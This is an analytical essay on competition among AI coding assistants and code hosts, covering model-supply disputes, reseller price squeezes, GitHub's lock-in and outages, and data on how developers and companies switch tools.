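Windsurf was also a small customer. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $4 billion in August 2025, so even if Windsurf had spent all its revenue on Claude, it would have provided only about 2%. Cursor and GitHub Copilot together accounted for $1.2 billion, or 30%, according to figures Willison quotes, so Anthropic would have taken a serious risk by cutting off either. OpenAI's weak point a year later was that few Cursor customers would have needed to install Codex. They could choose Claude, Gemini or Grok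 without leaving the editor, and those who insisted on OpenAI's models could have used their own API keys.

### The price squeeze

A lab can also put pressure on an outside tool while still selling it the model. Suppose a developer pays $20 a month for a coding assistant and uses $60 worth of a model at the published price. Serving that use costs the lab $24. A reseller, which buys the model to offer inside its own tool, pays the full $60. Another reseller has trained its own model to do the same work for $15.

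| Who sells the assistant | Customer pays | Model use costs the seller | Result per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reseller paying the published price | $20 | $60 | $40 loss |
| Lab that owns the model | $20 | $24 | $4 loss |
| Reseller with its own model | $20 | $15 | $5 profit |

A bulk discount would not be enough for the first reseller. To break even, it would have to buy the $60 worth of use for $20, which is less than the lab spends to provide it. It could instead limit its customers to $20 of use, but then the lab's own subscription would offer three times as much for the same price.

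The squeeze also costs the lab money. When the customer uses the first reseller's tool, the lab receives $60 and spends $24, for a profit of $36. When the same customer moves to the lab's own subscription, the lab loses $4, so it is $40 worse off. Accepting that loss makes sense only if the reseller could not have kept paying for long, or if the lab expects to earn more from the customer later. New products often have low prices to attract users, so cheap subscriptions don't prove that a lab is trying to destroy resellers, even though they hurt resellers either way.

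Some real subscriptions have been more generous than the one in this example. Willison paid Anthropic $100 for a month in which his use would have cost about $1,200 at API prices. His payment covered Anthropic's cost only if serving him cost less than about 8 cents per dollar of that use. Anthropic's average cost of about 15 cents per dollar of revenue isn't directly comparable, because subscribers like Willison get far more than a dollar's worth of use for each dollar they pay. Anthropic may have lost money on him or roughly broken even, but a reseller charging him the same $100 and paying the published API price would have lost about $1,100 that month.

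The clearest evidence of losses among resellers is about Windsurf. Sacra describes Windsurf's gross margin (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service) as materially negative, mainly because leading models cost more than Windsurf charged its users. Sacra considers this a problem for coding assistants in general. Windsurf reduced the problem partly by training its own model, SWE-1, and partly by letting companies run the product on their own servers and so take on some of the cost.

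Cursor's costs were probably high as well. If it accounted for half of the $1.2 billion that it and Copilot reportedly spent with Anthropic, it was spending about $600 million a year on Claude as of August 2025. Its annualized revenue had been just over $500 million in June, though it was growing quickly. This is weak evidence of an actual loss, because the equal split is a guess and the $1.2 billion comes from anonymous sources, but two changes Cursor made that year are consistent with one. In June it changed its $20 plan so that the fee covered about $20 of model use at API prices, and in October it launched Composer, which was cheaper to run. In the example, the first change takes the reseller from a $40 loss to breaking even, and the second brings it closer to the company with its own model.

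### Business customers start paying by use

By spring 2026, competing tools faced less price pressure when selling to large companies. Anthropic had changed its enterprise plan to $20 a month per person plus API prices for usage. Its spokesperson dated the change to November 2025, but existing customers found out only when they renewed their contracts. OpenAI began charging for Codex by the token on 2 April 2026 and moved existing enterprise customers over on 23 April. According to Willison, Codex's charges then appeared to match the API prices exactly.

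Under Anthropic's new plan, a business whose employee uses $60 worth of Claude pays $80 in all. A reseller that also pays $60 for the model can match that price and keep $20 for its own software. This may be one reason Cursor's revenue, most of which came from companies, held up in 2026.

Individuals could still get the large discounts, though Anthropic seems to have considered reducing them. In April, some users found that the $20 Pro plan no longer included Claude Code. After a strong backlash, the company said it was only testing the change on a small share of users, according to Axios' *Anthropic's growing pains mount ahead of OpenAI showdown*.

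Published prices were also rising. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much as GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as its predecessor for the same text. A reseller has to absorb the increase or pass it on to customers, but higher prices also make cheap alternatives more attractive. Matt Rogers, who runs the consumer-technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential" for the labs and growing. Such switching should help a tool that can send routine work to a cheap model of its own.

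### How well the defences worked

Windsurf stayed in business in 2025 because it had several suppliers, but the others could not fully replace the model many of its users wanted. It could still buy Claude through other hosts, but only as much as their spare capacity allowed. A year later, having several suppliers protected Cursor better, because several labs had strong coding models and one responded to OpenAI's notice by offering more. Every large supplier sells a competing assistant, but the suppliers also compete with each other, so they are unlikely to all withdraw at once.

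Open-weight models offer a different kind of protection, because a laboratory cannot take back weights that others have downloaded. Cursor built Composer on a model whose weights Moonshot had published, so it could continue to run and improve Composer whatever Moonshot did later. But Moonshot has no obligation to publish its next model, and a tool that relies on an old model will gradually fall behind.

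Windsurf's SWE-1 shows that having your own model is not enough if customers prefer someone else's. Windsurf recommended Gemini as the strong alternative to Claude, even though SWE-1 was free. SpaceX was better prepared because Grok 4.5 was already in Cursor on every plan. Constantin (2026) suggests in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that this weakened the threat to withdraw OpenAI's models. SpaceX could have run Cursor without those models, but it still negotiated for three months to keep them, apparently because it thought some customers would otherwise leave.

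Windsurf had less than a week to find new capacity, whereas Cursor's contract gave it 76 days, which it used to negotiate. But the same contract let OpenAI withdraw when Cursor changed hands. A start-up that hopes to be acquired should probably care as much about that clause as about the price of tokens, since buyers will pay less for a product that may lose its best models when it is sold.

### Why labs might keep selling to rivals

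Labs have reasons to keep supplying outside tools. Cursor and Copilot brought Anthropic nearly a third of its revenue in 2025 without Anthropic having to find those users itself, and they let developers try Claude in an editor they already liked. A lab known for cutting off customers may also lose companies it has not yet threatened, because they will train their own models or choose a more reliable supplier. Windsurf made a similar argument when it warned that Anthropic's conduct would harm many others in the industry.

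So far there is little sign of such a penalty. Claude Code kept growing quickly after Anthropic restricted subscriptions, and Anthropic remained an important supplier to Cursor. Neutral suppliers are also hard to find. After Windsurf lost access to Claude, it promoted Google's Gemini. A month later Google hired Windsurf's founders, and in November it launched a competing editor. Companies that host open-weight models are closer to neutral, but their models tend to be weaker.

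The labs also need outside tools less than they did. Willison interprets the move into business subscriptions as "cutting out the middlemen", because Claude Code now brings in directly much of the revenue that used to come through Cursor and Copilot. OpenAI has fewer developers using its own agent, so it still has more to gain from appearing in other companies' products. If Codex caught up with Claude Code, we expect OpenAI would become less generous toward outside tools.

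Competition law offers resellers limited help. We know of no competition case over any of the three disputes. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, and in 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a price-squeeze claim against a telephone company that had no duty under competition law to supply its rivals. European law is stricter. In a 2011 case about the Swedish operator TeliaSonera, the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant supplier can break the law by leaving its rivals too small a margin, even if it has no duty to supply them. But a reseller would first have to show that the lab was dominant, which is difficult while several companies sell comparable models. The EU also has rules that make it easier to change cloud provider, but as Constantin points out, they don't help customers whose provider cuts them off.

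## GitHub's code hosting: a lead that outlasted Google's and Microsoft's rivals

Developers have switched coding assistants within months, but GitHub has led code hosting for about fifteen years. Google and Microsoft both ran competing services, then closed them and moved their own projects to GitHub.

A code host stores the shared copy of a project, where a team reports bugs, reviews changes and merges them. Most teams record those changes with Git, a free program from 2005 that gives every developer a complete copy of the code and its history. Git works without a central host, but running a shared copy was tedious. GitHub opened in 2008 as a "social coding" site, and Cursor's *Git at any scale* gives its slogan as "Git repository hosting: no longer a pain in the ass."

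### How its rivals closed

SourceForge, launched in 1999, was then the best-known home for open-source software. New projects had to apply for space there, and outsiders usually sent in their changes as files. On GitHub anyone could start a project at once, copy someone else's, change the copy and propose the change with a pull request. Black Duck, a software company, counted more commits to GitHub's projects in early 2011 than to SourceForge's or Google Code's. SourceForge had already lost the lead when it began adding advertising software to some downloads in 2013, which damaged its reputation.

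Google Code and Microsoft's CodePlex both opened in 2006, two years before GitHub, and their owners could easily afford to run them. But both started with systems older than Git, while GitHub built its whole service around Git in 2008. Google Code added Git in 2011 and CodePlex added it in 2012.

Google (2015) announced in March 2015 that it would close its code hosting service the following January. Many projects had left for GitHub and Bitbucket, another host, and Google had moved nearly a thousand of its own to GitHub. A growing share of the remaining projects were spam or abuse, and dealing with them took up almost all of the administrators' time. Microsoft announced the closure of CodePlex in *Shutting down CodePlex* (2017), calling GitHub "the de facto place for open source sharing" and reporting that fewer than 350 CodePlex projects had received a commit in the past 30 days.

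Companies tend to blame the market rather than their own decisions in closing notices, and neither of these notices mentions how late the service was to support Git. Better evidence is that Google and Microsoft moved their own projects to a competitor because the contributors were there, even though they could have kept them on their own sites at almost no cost.

In June 2018 Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub for $7.5 billion in shares. It wanted to sell GitHub to more large companies and to bring its own cloud and tools to GitHub's 28 million developers. Microsoft already depended on the site, where its open-source projects had more than 16,000 contributors in 2017, more than any other organisation's. Some developers distrusted the new owner, and GitLab, a rival host, reported ten times its usual number of imports around the announcement. GitHub kept growing anyway, and Microsoft reported 225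 million users in July 2026, though many accounts are presumably inactive.

### What holds a project in place

Hosting for public projects has a network effect, meaning it becomes more useful as more people use it. Someone who finds a fault in a free payment library is more likely to fix it if they already have an account on the library's host and know how to propose a change there. Maintainers therefore choose the host with the most contributors, and contributors go where the projects are. A developer can easily have accounts on two hosts, but a project needs one official copy, so multi-homing weakens the network effect much less for code hosts than for assistants. A host that loses users also becomes less useful to those who remain, as happened in Google Code's last years.

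GitHub's network effect is weak for a company's private code because only employees contribute to it. New staff probably know GitHub already, and makers of other tools tend to support it first, but neither advantage would stop a determined company from leaving.

The stored history matters to both private and public projects. Git copies the code and its past versions to every developer's computer, but the bug reports and the discussions of each change exist only on the host. Two years after the online shop fixes its double charge, a developer who wonders why the server checks a payment number before charging a card can find the reason in the old pull request. When CodePlex closed, project owners could import their code, licences and documentation into GitHub straight away, but the tool for moving bug reports was not ready.

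Testing and release systems also depend on the host. When a developer opens a pull request, the host starts the automatic checks, blocks the merge if they fail, and may start the release after the merge. GitHub lists Git storage, merge rules, its testing service Actions, search, notifications, permissions and webhooks (messages that alert other programs to a change) among the systems that a single pull request can involve. The instructions for the checks are files in the project and move with it, but they often rely on one host's features and on passwords and keys that the company stores there.

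Finally, the host controls who can see and change the code, and records who approved each change. A bank may need to show an auditor that every change was reviewed before release by someone other than the person who wrote it. If the bank changes hosts, it has to recreate those rules exactly and keep the old records readable, possibly for years.

### What a company with 500 developers would have to move

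The table estimates how many working hours such a company would need to leave its code host and to replace its coding assistant. The company has 1,000 repositories (separately stored projects) and 40 other tools connected to the host. All the hours are invented, and a real company's could easily be half or double these.

| Item | Leaving the code host | Replacing the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Code and its history | Copy and check: 200 | None |
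| Fault reports and reviews | Convert and restore links: 500 | None |
| Tests and releases | Convert and rerun in each repository: 3,000 | Rewrite scripts that call the old tool: 200 |
| Passwords and keys | Reissue and install: 400 | Issue new ones: 50 |
| Permissions and merge rules | Rebuild and test: 300 | Set what the agent may read and run: 100 |
| Audit records | Export, store and explain to auditors: 200 | Set up new usage logs: 50 |
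| Connected tools | Reconnect 40: 800 | Reconnect a few: 100 |
| Guidance files for agents | None | Adapt: 250 |
| Security review and contract | 200 | 200 |
| Staff time to adjust | One day each: 4,000 | Half a day each: 2,000 |
| **Total hours** | **9,600** | **2,950** |

At $100 an hour, leaving the host costs $960,000 and replacing the assistant costs $295,000. The gap is much wider relative to what the company could save. GitHub's plan for large companies has a list price of $21 per user a month, or $126,000 a year for this company. Even if the new host were free, the company would need more than seven years to recover the cost of moving. An assistant at about $126 per user a month, the average for early users of Claude Code, costs the company $756,000 a year. Switching to a rival at half that price would pay for itself in about nine months.

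A rival host therefore can't win this customer on price and would need to be much better at something else. Switching hosts is also riskier than switching assistants, because a mistake in moving the release system could stop the whole company from shipping software.

### Why GitLab and Bitbucket survived

The work of switching also protects GitHub's smaller competitors from GitHub. A company that built its tests and audit records around GitLab would have to spend thousands of hours to leave.

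GitLab and Bitbucket won customers by serving private code, where the network effect matters least. GitLab let companies run the service on their own machines, which suited firms that could not put code in someone else's cloud. It also included automatic testing several years before GitHub released its own in 2019. Bitbucket offered small teams free private projects while GitHub still charged for them, and its owner, Atlassian, linked it closely to Jira, the planning tool that many companies already used. Google Code and CodePlex competed mainly for public projects, where GitHub was strongest.

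Some companies use two hosts. Datadog, which makes monitoring software, treats GitHub as the official home of its code but runs almost all of its internal tests on its own GitLab installation. An internal program keeps the two in sync. This arrangement, which has lasted more than a decade, shows that a rival can take over a valuable part of the work without replacing GitHub.

### How GitHub gains from rival assistants

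Microsoft said in July 2026 that every major coding agent runs on GitHub and that one in three pull requests there involves an agent. By October agents were opening more than a third of all pull requests, and the number they opened had grown sixfold in six months, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*.

GitHub can earn money from this work whichever assistant does it. Companies pay GitHub per developer and, beyond a free allowance, for the minutes their tests run. If Claude Code opens more pull requests, GitHub runs more tests. A customer that uses several assistants also has a greater need for one place to review all their work.

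But GitHub earns much less from hosting code than the maker of a coding assistant earns from writing it. Suppose each of the 500 developers has Claude Code open 20 extra pull requests a month, and each pull request needs 30 minutes of testing. GitHub charges about $0.006 a minute for a small Linux machine, so the 300,000 minutes would bring in about $1,800. Anthropic would receive $63,000, at $126 per developer. The extra work on free public projects adds to GitHub's costs and brings in almost no revenue.

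Hosting also gave Copilot little protection, because a rival agent needs only a developer's own copy of the project. GitHub could try to block or slow rival agents, but customers want to use them, and restricting them would give customers a good reason to consider GitLab. GitHub describes its role as supporting developers "on an open and extensible platform". That openness keeps customers on GitHub but also lets them choose Claude Code over Copilot, so Microsoft could not fully use its lead in hosting to defend its lead in coding assistants.

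### Outages under agent traffic

Agents are now testing GitHub's hold on its customers by producing far more work than GitHub had planned for. They opened about 4 million pull requests in September 2025 and more than 17 million in March 2026, according to Open Source For You. GitHub set out in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, but by February 2026 it had decided it needed to design for thirty times its current scale.

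On 23 April a fault in GitHub's merge queue, which combines approved changes in order, silently undid earlier work in some projects. It affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 repositories. Nothing was permanently lost, but storing the correct version of code is a host's most basic job. In May, *GitHub Reliability Crisis* (2026) cited an outside tracker that put GitHub's 90-day uptime at 86%. It also reported that Mitchell Hashimoto, a well-known programmer and company founder, was leaving after 18 years because outages blocked his work almost every day.

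The longest of that summer's outages came on 17 August, when traffic reached a new peak and one component failed to scale with it. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* reports that the outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes and attributes it to insufficient capacity. The company had added more than 3 million processor cores and was moving to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, which by then carried about 58% of its load, up from 12% in May. Owning a cloud helped Microsoft here, but GitHub attributed some earlier outages to Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is building a GitHub competitor that could challenge its biggest investor*.

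Outages can affect whether moving makes financial sense. If each of the 500 developers loses two hours of work in a bad outage, the company loses $100,000, and about ten such outages would cost as much as leaving. A few outages a year are therefore probably tolerable, but serious problems every month would not be.

So far there is no sign that customers are leaving GitHub in large numbers. Monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August, even while the problems were at their worst. This growth is weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks, because a customer's agents can double its commits while its managers plan to leave. In *Microsoft's GitHub Sees Booming Traffic—and Outages—as AI Agents Flood Platform*, Holmes mentions companies that hold contests to see which programmers can use the most AI, so some of the traffic may have little value even to the people producing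 it.

### New hosts from the makers of assistants

Cursor launched a code-hosting service, Origin, on the day of GitHub's August outage, three days after SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. Customers on paid plans can store projects there, review pull requests and ask agents to change the code they are viewing. Cursor had bought Graphite, a code-review company, the previous December, and one of Graphite's founders leads Origin, according to 钟 (2026) in *Cursor 正式上线代码托管平台 Origin，与 GitHub 全球故障同日引爆 AI 编码竞赛*.

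Customers can use Origin without leaving GitHub, which avoids most of the costs in the table. According to Cursor's *Origin Code Hosting* (2026), a team can sync a GitHub project and review it in Cursor, and comments appear on both sites within seconds. GitHub keeps the official copy of those projects. New projects can start on Origin, and two outside testing services connected to it can run the instructions a company wrote for GitHub Actions, which removes much of the largest technical item in the table.

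钟 argues that if developers come to prefer reviewing code in Cursor, the official copy will eventually follow. This is plausible for small teams, but the Datadog case shows that a company can keep review and the official copy in separate places for many years. As long as the official copy stays on GitHub, so do the permissions, the audit records and the subscription. 钟 also warns companies that Cursor had not published its data terms and that it was unclear how customers could move their code out.

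OpenAI started by building a code host for its own use, after GitHub outages had interrupted its engineers. The host, called Pando, has handled real work since April 2026. According to Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, two developers or agents who save changes to Pando at the same time compete only if they change the same branch, a separate line of work within the project. The drawback is that someone who reads several branches at once may see them as they were at slightly different moments. OpenAI reports that the median time to save a change fell by nearly 80%.

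According to *OpenAI Pando* (2026), one engineer designed the system, a team of agents wrote it, and it went from design to use in ten weeks. Anthropic went further and replaced Git itself with a system called Scion. *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* (Rojas, 2026) describes a lab, apparently Anthropic, where merges rose to more than 30,000 a day by September and engineers built the replacement in five months.

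These customers are unusual, with exceptional engineers and far more agent traffic than an ordinary company. Their systems show that software for storing code is no longer hard to build, but that difficulty was probably never GitHub's main protection. OpenAI still publishes its improvements to Git on GitHub, where outside programmers can find them.

OpenAI also wants to offer hosting to customers. On 4 November it announced it would buy Pierre, a start-up that stores code for AI products, and add Pierre's hosting features to Codex, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI to acquire developer tooling startup Pierre Computer*. The purchase still needs regulatory approval, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI to Acquire Pierre Computer Company* (2026).

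### What agents could erode

Agents could do much of the work of moving to these hosts. Copying code, converting bug reports, rewriting test instructions and reconnecting tools take 4,500 of the 9,600 hours in the example. If agents cut those 4,500 hours by 80%, the total falls to 6,000 hours, or $600,000 before the cost of running the agents. Even if the new host were free, the savings would take almost five years to cover the cost of the move.

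Most of the remaining hours involve people. An agent can copy the merge rules, but someone has to confirm that the rules still satisfy the auditors and accept responsibility if they don't. Staff would probably need less time to adjust if agents did most of the saving and merging, because they would use the host less themselves. Habit, which accounts for the most hours in the example, would then matter less.

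The network effect among public projects looks harder to weaken. Agents could remove some of the inconvenience of an unfamiliar site by preparing changes for projects on any host. But when agents make changes easy to send, maintainers have more reason to ask who is sending them, and a contributor's years of public work on GitHub help show whom to trust. That reputation carries over to a new host only if maintainers there accept it.

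Code that never reaches GitHub may be a bigger threat to it than code that leaves. Lovable, a service that builds websites and apps from a written description, stores its users' projects with Pierre. *GitHub不堪重负！OpenAI收购替代品，A社原地自研，马斯克也要搞* (听雨, 2026) reports that Lovable was creating more than 8 million repositories a week in August. That is about 35 million a month, compared with roughly 24 million new repositories a month on all of GitHub. Most of Lovable's are probably small and soon abandoned, with no outside contributors or auditors. But the few that grow into real businesses could build up their reviews, tests and permissions on another host from the start, because their owners have nothing on GitHub to move.

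## How easily developers and companies switch assistants

Replacing a coding assistant takes much less work than leaving a code host, but we can't infer from this how often developers switch. Many never switch outright because they use several assistants at once.

### How many assistants developers use

Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues surveyed 99 developers with at least three years' experience. Their paper, *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), reports that 58 used Claude Code, 53 used Copilot and 51 used Cursor. Those figures add up to 162, so between 32 and 81 of the developers used more than one of the three.

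The survey probably overstates how many ordinary developers use more than one assistant. The researchers emailed 4,141 people who had been active in public AI projects on GitHub, including those of Cursor and Claude Code, and only 6% replied. They also watched 13 other developers work for 45 minutes each, and four of them used two tools in that time.

A larger poll, run by Stack Overflow in April 2026, supports the same conclusion. Among full-stack developers, 65% chose Copilot and 50% chose Claude Code, so at least 15% must have chosen both. Although 68% of respondents preferred a single, predictable agent to several agents working together, a developer with that preference can still keep two products and run one at a time.

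Most developers seem to have a clear favourite, since about four in five Claude Code users in JetBrains' mid-2026 survey used it as their main tool. A second assistant probably gets a small part of the work, but developers can switch to it when the first one fails or reaches its usage limit. *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026* (Orosz, 2026) found that more engineers were reaching these limits.

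### Habits and colleagues at Microsoft

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers between January and April 2026, as Copilot's terminal agent spread through the company. Microsoft can see which tools its engineers open, so the study didn't have to rely on their memory, as surveys do. To study who adopted the agent, the researchers left out engineers who had access to Claude Code. They counted engineers as having kept the agent if they used it on at least 5 of the first 14 days.

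Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the terminal agent, but their odds of keeping it were 12–15% lower. That would reduce a 50% chance to 46% or 47%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest the odds were lower because these engineers had a familiar tool to fall back on. If so, habit made only a small difference.

Colleagues seem to matter more. An engineer's odds of trying the agent were 216% higher when over a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used it, which would raise a 5% chance of trying it in a given week to about 14%. Part of this may not be influence, since similar people often work together and some managers may have told their teams to use the agent. But if much of it is influence, a team's habits can delay a switch and then speed it up once enough members have changed.

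Shortly after the study period ended, Microsoft announced internally that most of its engineers would lose their Claude Code licences in about a month, and directed them to Copilot's terminal agent. Microsoft therefore considered about a month enough to replace an assistant at a very large company. The switch was unusually easy because Microsoft owns Copilot and needed no new supplier contract.

Microsoft also had some evidence that its engineers would not become less productive. Engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot's terminal agent than they did in weeks without it. The increase for Claude Code was 11%. This is weak evidence that Copilot was better, because the researchers work for Microsoft, the two products had gone to different parts of the company, and a merged pull request can be trivial.

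### Companies add a supplier before they drop one

Payment records give a better view of companies that choose freely. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays invoices for businesses, tracks how many of its customers pay each AI supplier. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that in January 2026 about 4% of OpenAI's customers cancelled, as did a similar share of Anthropic's. At that monthly rate, about 39% would leave within a year (1 − 0.96¹² ≈ 0.39). Losses on that scale are compatible with Anthropic's revenue retention of about 900%, because the customers who stay can increase their spending.

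Ramp concluded that businesses were not replacing OpenAI with Anthropic, because the two had the same cancellation rate and 79% of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI. But the figures don't fully rule out replacement. Anthropic's share of businesses rose from 16.7% to 19.5% in January. After allowing for cancellations, about 3.5% of all businesses must have started paying Anthropic, while about 1.5% cancelled OpenAI. Up to two-fifths of Anthropic's new customers could therefore have been former OpenAI customers.

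By April, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with 34.4% of businesses using Anthropic and 32.3% using OpenAI. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) adds that 52% of businesses that used at least one of the two suppliers used both.

| Share of businesses on Ramp that pay | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Both OpenAI and Anthropic | 16% | 23% |
| OpenAI but not Anthropic | 20% | 9% |
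| Anthropic but not OpenAI | 4% | 12% |

The share of companies paying only OpenAI roughly halved in three months. The simplest explanation is that many companies added Anthropic, and that some either dropped OpenAI later or chose Anthropic as their first supplier. In January, Ramp wrote that the share paying both would shrink if companies were only trying out a second supplier before choosing one. That share had grown by April, though three months is a short time for a company to decide.

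These figures cover chatbots and other AI services as well as coding. Ramp's customers are also more likely to pay for AI than American businesses overall. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) found that 50.4% of them did in March, while the government's estimate for American businesses was 18.9%. The index counts a company that pays $20 the same as one that pays $2 million, as The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) points out.

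Spending totals have the opposite weakness. They can rise while users leave, as happened to Cursor in 2026. Fortune's *As AI investors fret over ROI, these startups attracted serious cash* (2025) reports that Brex, another card company, named Cursor its fastest-growing software supplier of 2025, with spending up every month.

### How work moves between models

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies substitution between AI models rather than the assistants built on them. It uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one interface. Developers who use OpenRouter can change models with very little effort, so if ease of switching were all that mattered, they should quickly shift work to a good new model.

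In the weeks around most releases, new models drew little use away from other companies' models. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's and Google's models barely changed. In August, xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 gained a huge share within a week, helped by subsidies that made it free in a popular coding tool, but use of Claude 4 Sonnet stayed on its previous trend.

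Over several months, however, the rankings changed completely. None of the ten most used models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier, and Grok Code Fast 1 had replaced Claude as the leading model for programming. Both findings make sense if people keep using a familiar model for existing work and choose a newer one for new work. But Demirer and colleagues compared only total use in the 20 days before and after each release. They could not follow individual users, and another event in the same weeks could have distorted the comparison.

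MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* offers three possible reasons why people keep using old models. Testing a new one may cost more than it appears to, developers may have built their programs around the old one, or the models may differ in ways that tests don't measure.

Price has a surprisingly weak effect on which host customers use, even when the product is the same. Several companies host identical open-weight models on OpenRouter, often at different prices. Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, which means a host that cuts its price by 10% gets about 12% more use. If customers always chose the cheapest host, the response would be far larger. OpenRouter chooses the host automatically for some requests, partly by price, so customers' own choices may respond to price even less.

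Demirer and colleagues also examined records from Microsoft's cloud, where the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still gave over 90% of their use to one model, which the researchers take as a sign of experimentation. We can learn little from these data about loyalty to any one AI lab, because nearly all the models in them were OpenAI's. A firm counted as using more than one model if it used two from OpenAI, but might not if it used one through Microsoft and bought Claude directly from Anthropic. Fradkin had earlier found, in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once.

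### What a new assistant requires

The work of switching differs so much between a single developer and a company that one estimate can't cover both.

| Item | One developer | A company |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction files | Copy or rename a text file | Check the files in every project with the new agent |
| Connections to other systems | Sign in again | Decide what the agent may read and change in each system |
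| Saved commands and automatic checks | Adapt a few | Rewrite and test everything that calls the old agent |
| Habits | A few slower days | The same for every developer, plus new training |
| Security review | None | Examine how the supplier stores and uses code |
| Contract and budget | Cancel a monthly plan | Agree a price, find the money and perhaps pay for both products for a time |

Very small companies switch assistants much as individual developers do. *How 10 tech companies choose the next generation of dev tools* (Orosz, 2026) describes a start-up with five engineers that tries new tools for two weeks and keeps those its developers like. The start-up went from an even split between Cursor and Claude Code to almost everyone using Claude Code in six months. At companies with about 150 engineers or more, security reviews, compliance rules and budgets slow the decision considerably.

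Large companies can also move quickly. Wealthsimple, a Canadian financial company with about 600 engineers, spent two months choosing a code review tool. But its chief technology officer decided to give everyone Claude Code based largely on personal conviction, supported by some usage data.

### Shared formats, and features that work against them

Three shared formats reduce the technical part of this work. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024, connects agents to other systems. Suppose the online shop wants its agent to check payment records. The shop writes a small program, called a server, that lists the available actions, such as looking up an order, and the information each one needs. The harness passes the list to the model. When the model requests an action, the harness sends the request to the server and returns the result to the model.

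Any assistant that supports the protocol can use the same server, so a company with 3 such assistants and 40 other systems needs 40 servers, one for each system. Without a shared format, it might need 3 × 40 = 120 separate connections. Even with the protocol, the company still has to decide what each new assistant may do.

AGENTS.md does something similar for guidance files. One start-up in Orosz's article maintains both AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files and uses them with Claude Code, Cursor and a separate code-review product. A team that switches assistants may need to reword instructions it wrote to correct one model's recurring mistakes, but it doesn't have to start again.

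The Agent Client Protocol, which the editor company Zed introduced in 2025, connects agents to editors. Developers whose editor supports it can switch agents without learning a new editor. This works only while agent makers support the protocol, and Google stopped supporting it when it replaced Gemini CLI.

Other features could make switching harder again. An assistant becomes more useful as it remembers a developer's preferences and past corrections, which a new product would have to learn from the beginning. This memory is a much stronger reason to stay if it exists only on the supplier's servers, in a form that other products can't read, than if it is a readable text file that the developer can take along.

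Managed cloud agents probably take the most work to replace. They run on the supplier's computers, so a company has to set up its project there, store passwords and keys, and connect the agent to its other services. An engineer in Orosz's article likes to start Cursor's cloud agents from Slack or the planning tool Linear. For small changes, the code goes from the agent to GitHub and then into the live product without anyone downloading it. A replacement would have to handle all of these steps reliably, whereas a developer can try a terminal agent on one task and then delete it.

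### JetBrains and OpenCode

Some companies try to profit from customers who want to be able to switch assistants. JetBrains has sold code editors since the early 2000s, competing for most of that time with free ones such as Eclipse and, later, Visual Studio Code. Its editors analyse particular programming languages in enough detail to do things like rename a function throughout a project without breaking the program. JetBrains sells subscriptions to these editors, so it can earn money whichever company's agent a developer runs in them.

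This helps JetBrains' editors more than its own AI products. In mid-2026, 39% of Copilot users ran it in a JetBrains editor at least some of the time, according to JetBrains. Since 21% of developers used Copilot, that is about 8% of all developers, nearly as many as the 9% who used JetBrains' own assistant or agent. If a customer pays for Codex through a ChatGPT subscription, JetBrains earns nothing from the model but keeps the customer for its editor.

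JetBrains' editor business is at risk if developers who work mainly through agents stop needing an advanced editor. The company has responded with Air, a program for running agents from several companies at once, and Central, which lets a company manage agents across its tools. Central could become hard to leave if customers keep their permissions and records there. In that case, JetBrains' neutrality among agent makers would have helped it win those customers, but the stored permissions and records would be why they stayed.

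OpenCode is free, and developers can pay a model supplier directly, so its maker needs another source of income. One is Zen, a service that sells access to models the team has tested with OpenCode. We have found no revenue figures for Zen, but OpenRouter's fee gives an idea of what an intermediary can earn. OpenRouter charges 5.5% when customers buy credits, or $3.30 on $60 of model use.

If 7% of about 25 million professional developers used OpenCode, and each bought $20 of model use a month through its maker at the same fee, the maker would collect about $23 million a year in fees. The real figure is probably much lower, because many users have their own accounts with the AI labs. $23 million would be plenty for a small team but far too little to train a leading model.

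A neutral company can also offer savings that a laboratory has little reason to recommend. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. A tool that sent easy tasks to cheap models could charge customers part of what it saved them. It would have to choose those tasks well, because one bad fix can waste engineering time worth more than hundreds of cheap requests save.

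Neutrality is a good reason to choose a product, but we doubt that it gives a lasting advantage. Copilot, Cursor and Antigravity also offer models from several laboratories. They have a reason to favour their owners' models, and JetBrains and OpenCode mostly don't, but many customers may care only that the model they want is available. A neutral tool also depends on its suppliers. Anthropic, for example, blocked the use of Claude subscriptions in OpenCode. Shared formats make it easy to change models inside a neutral tool, but they also make it easier to leave that tool.

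### The case that switching will slow down

The opposing view is that the market has moved quickly only because it is young. Once large companies have signed contracts, completed audits and trained staff, they may stay with a supplier even when a rival has a better product.

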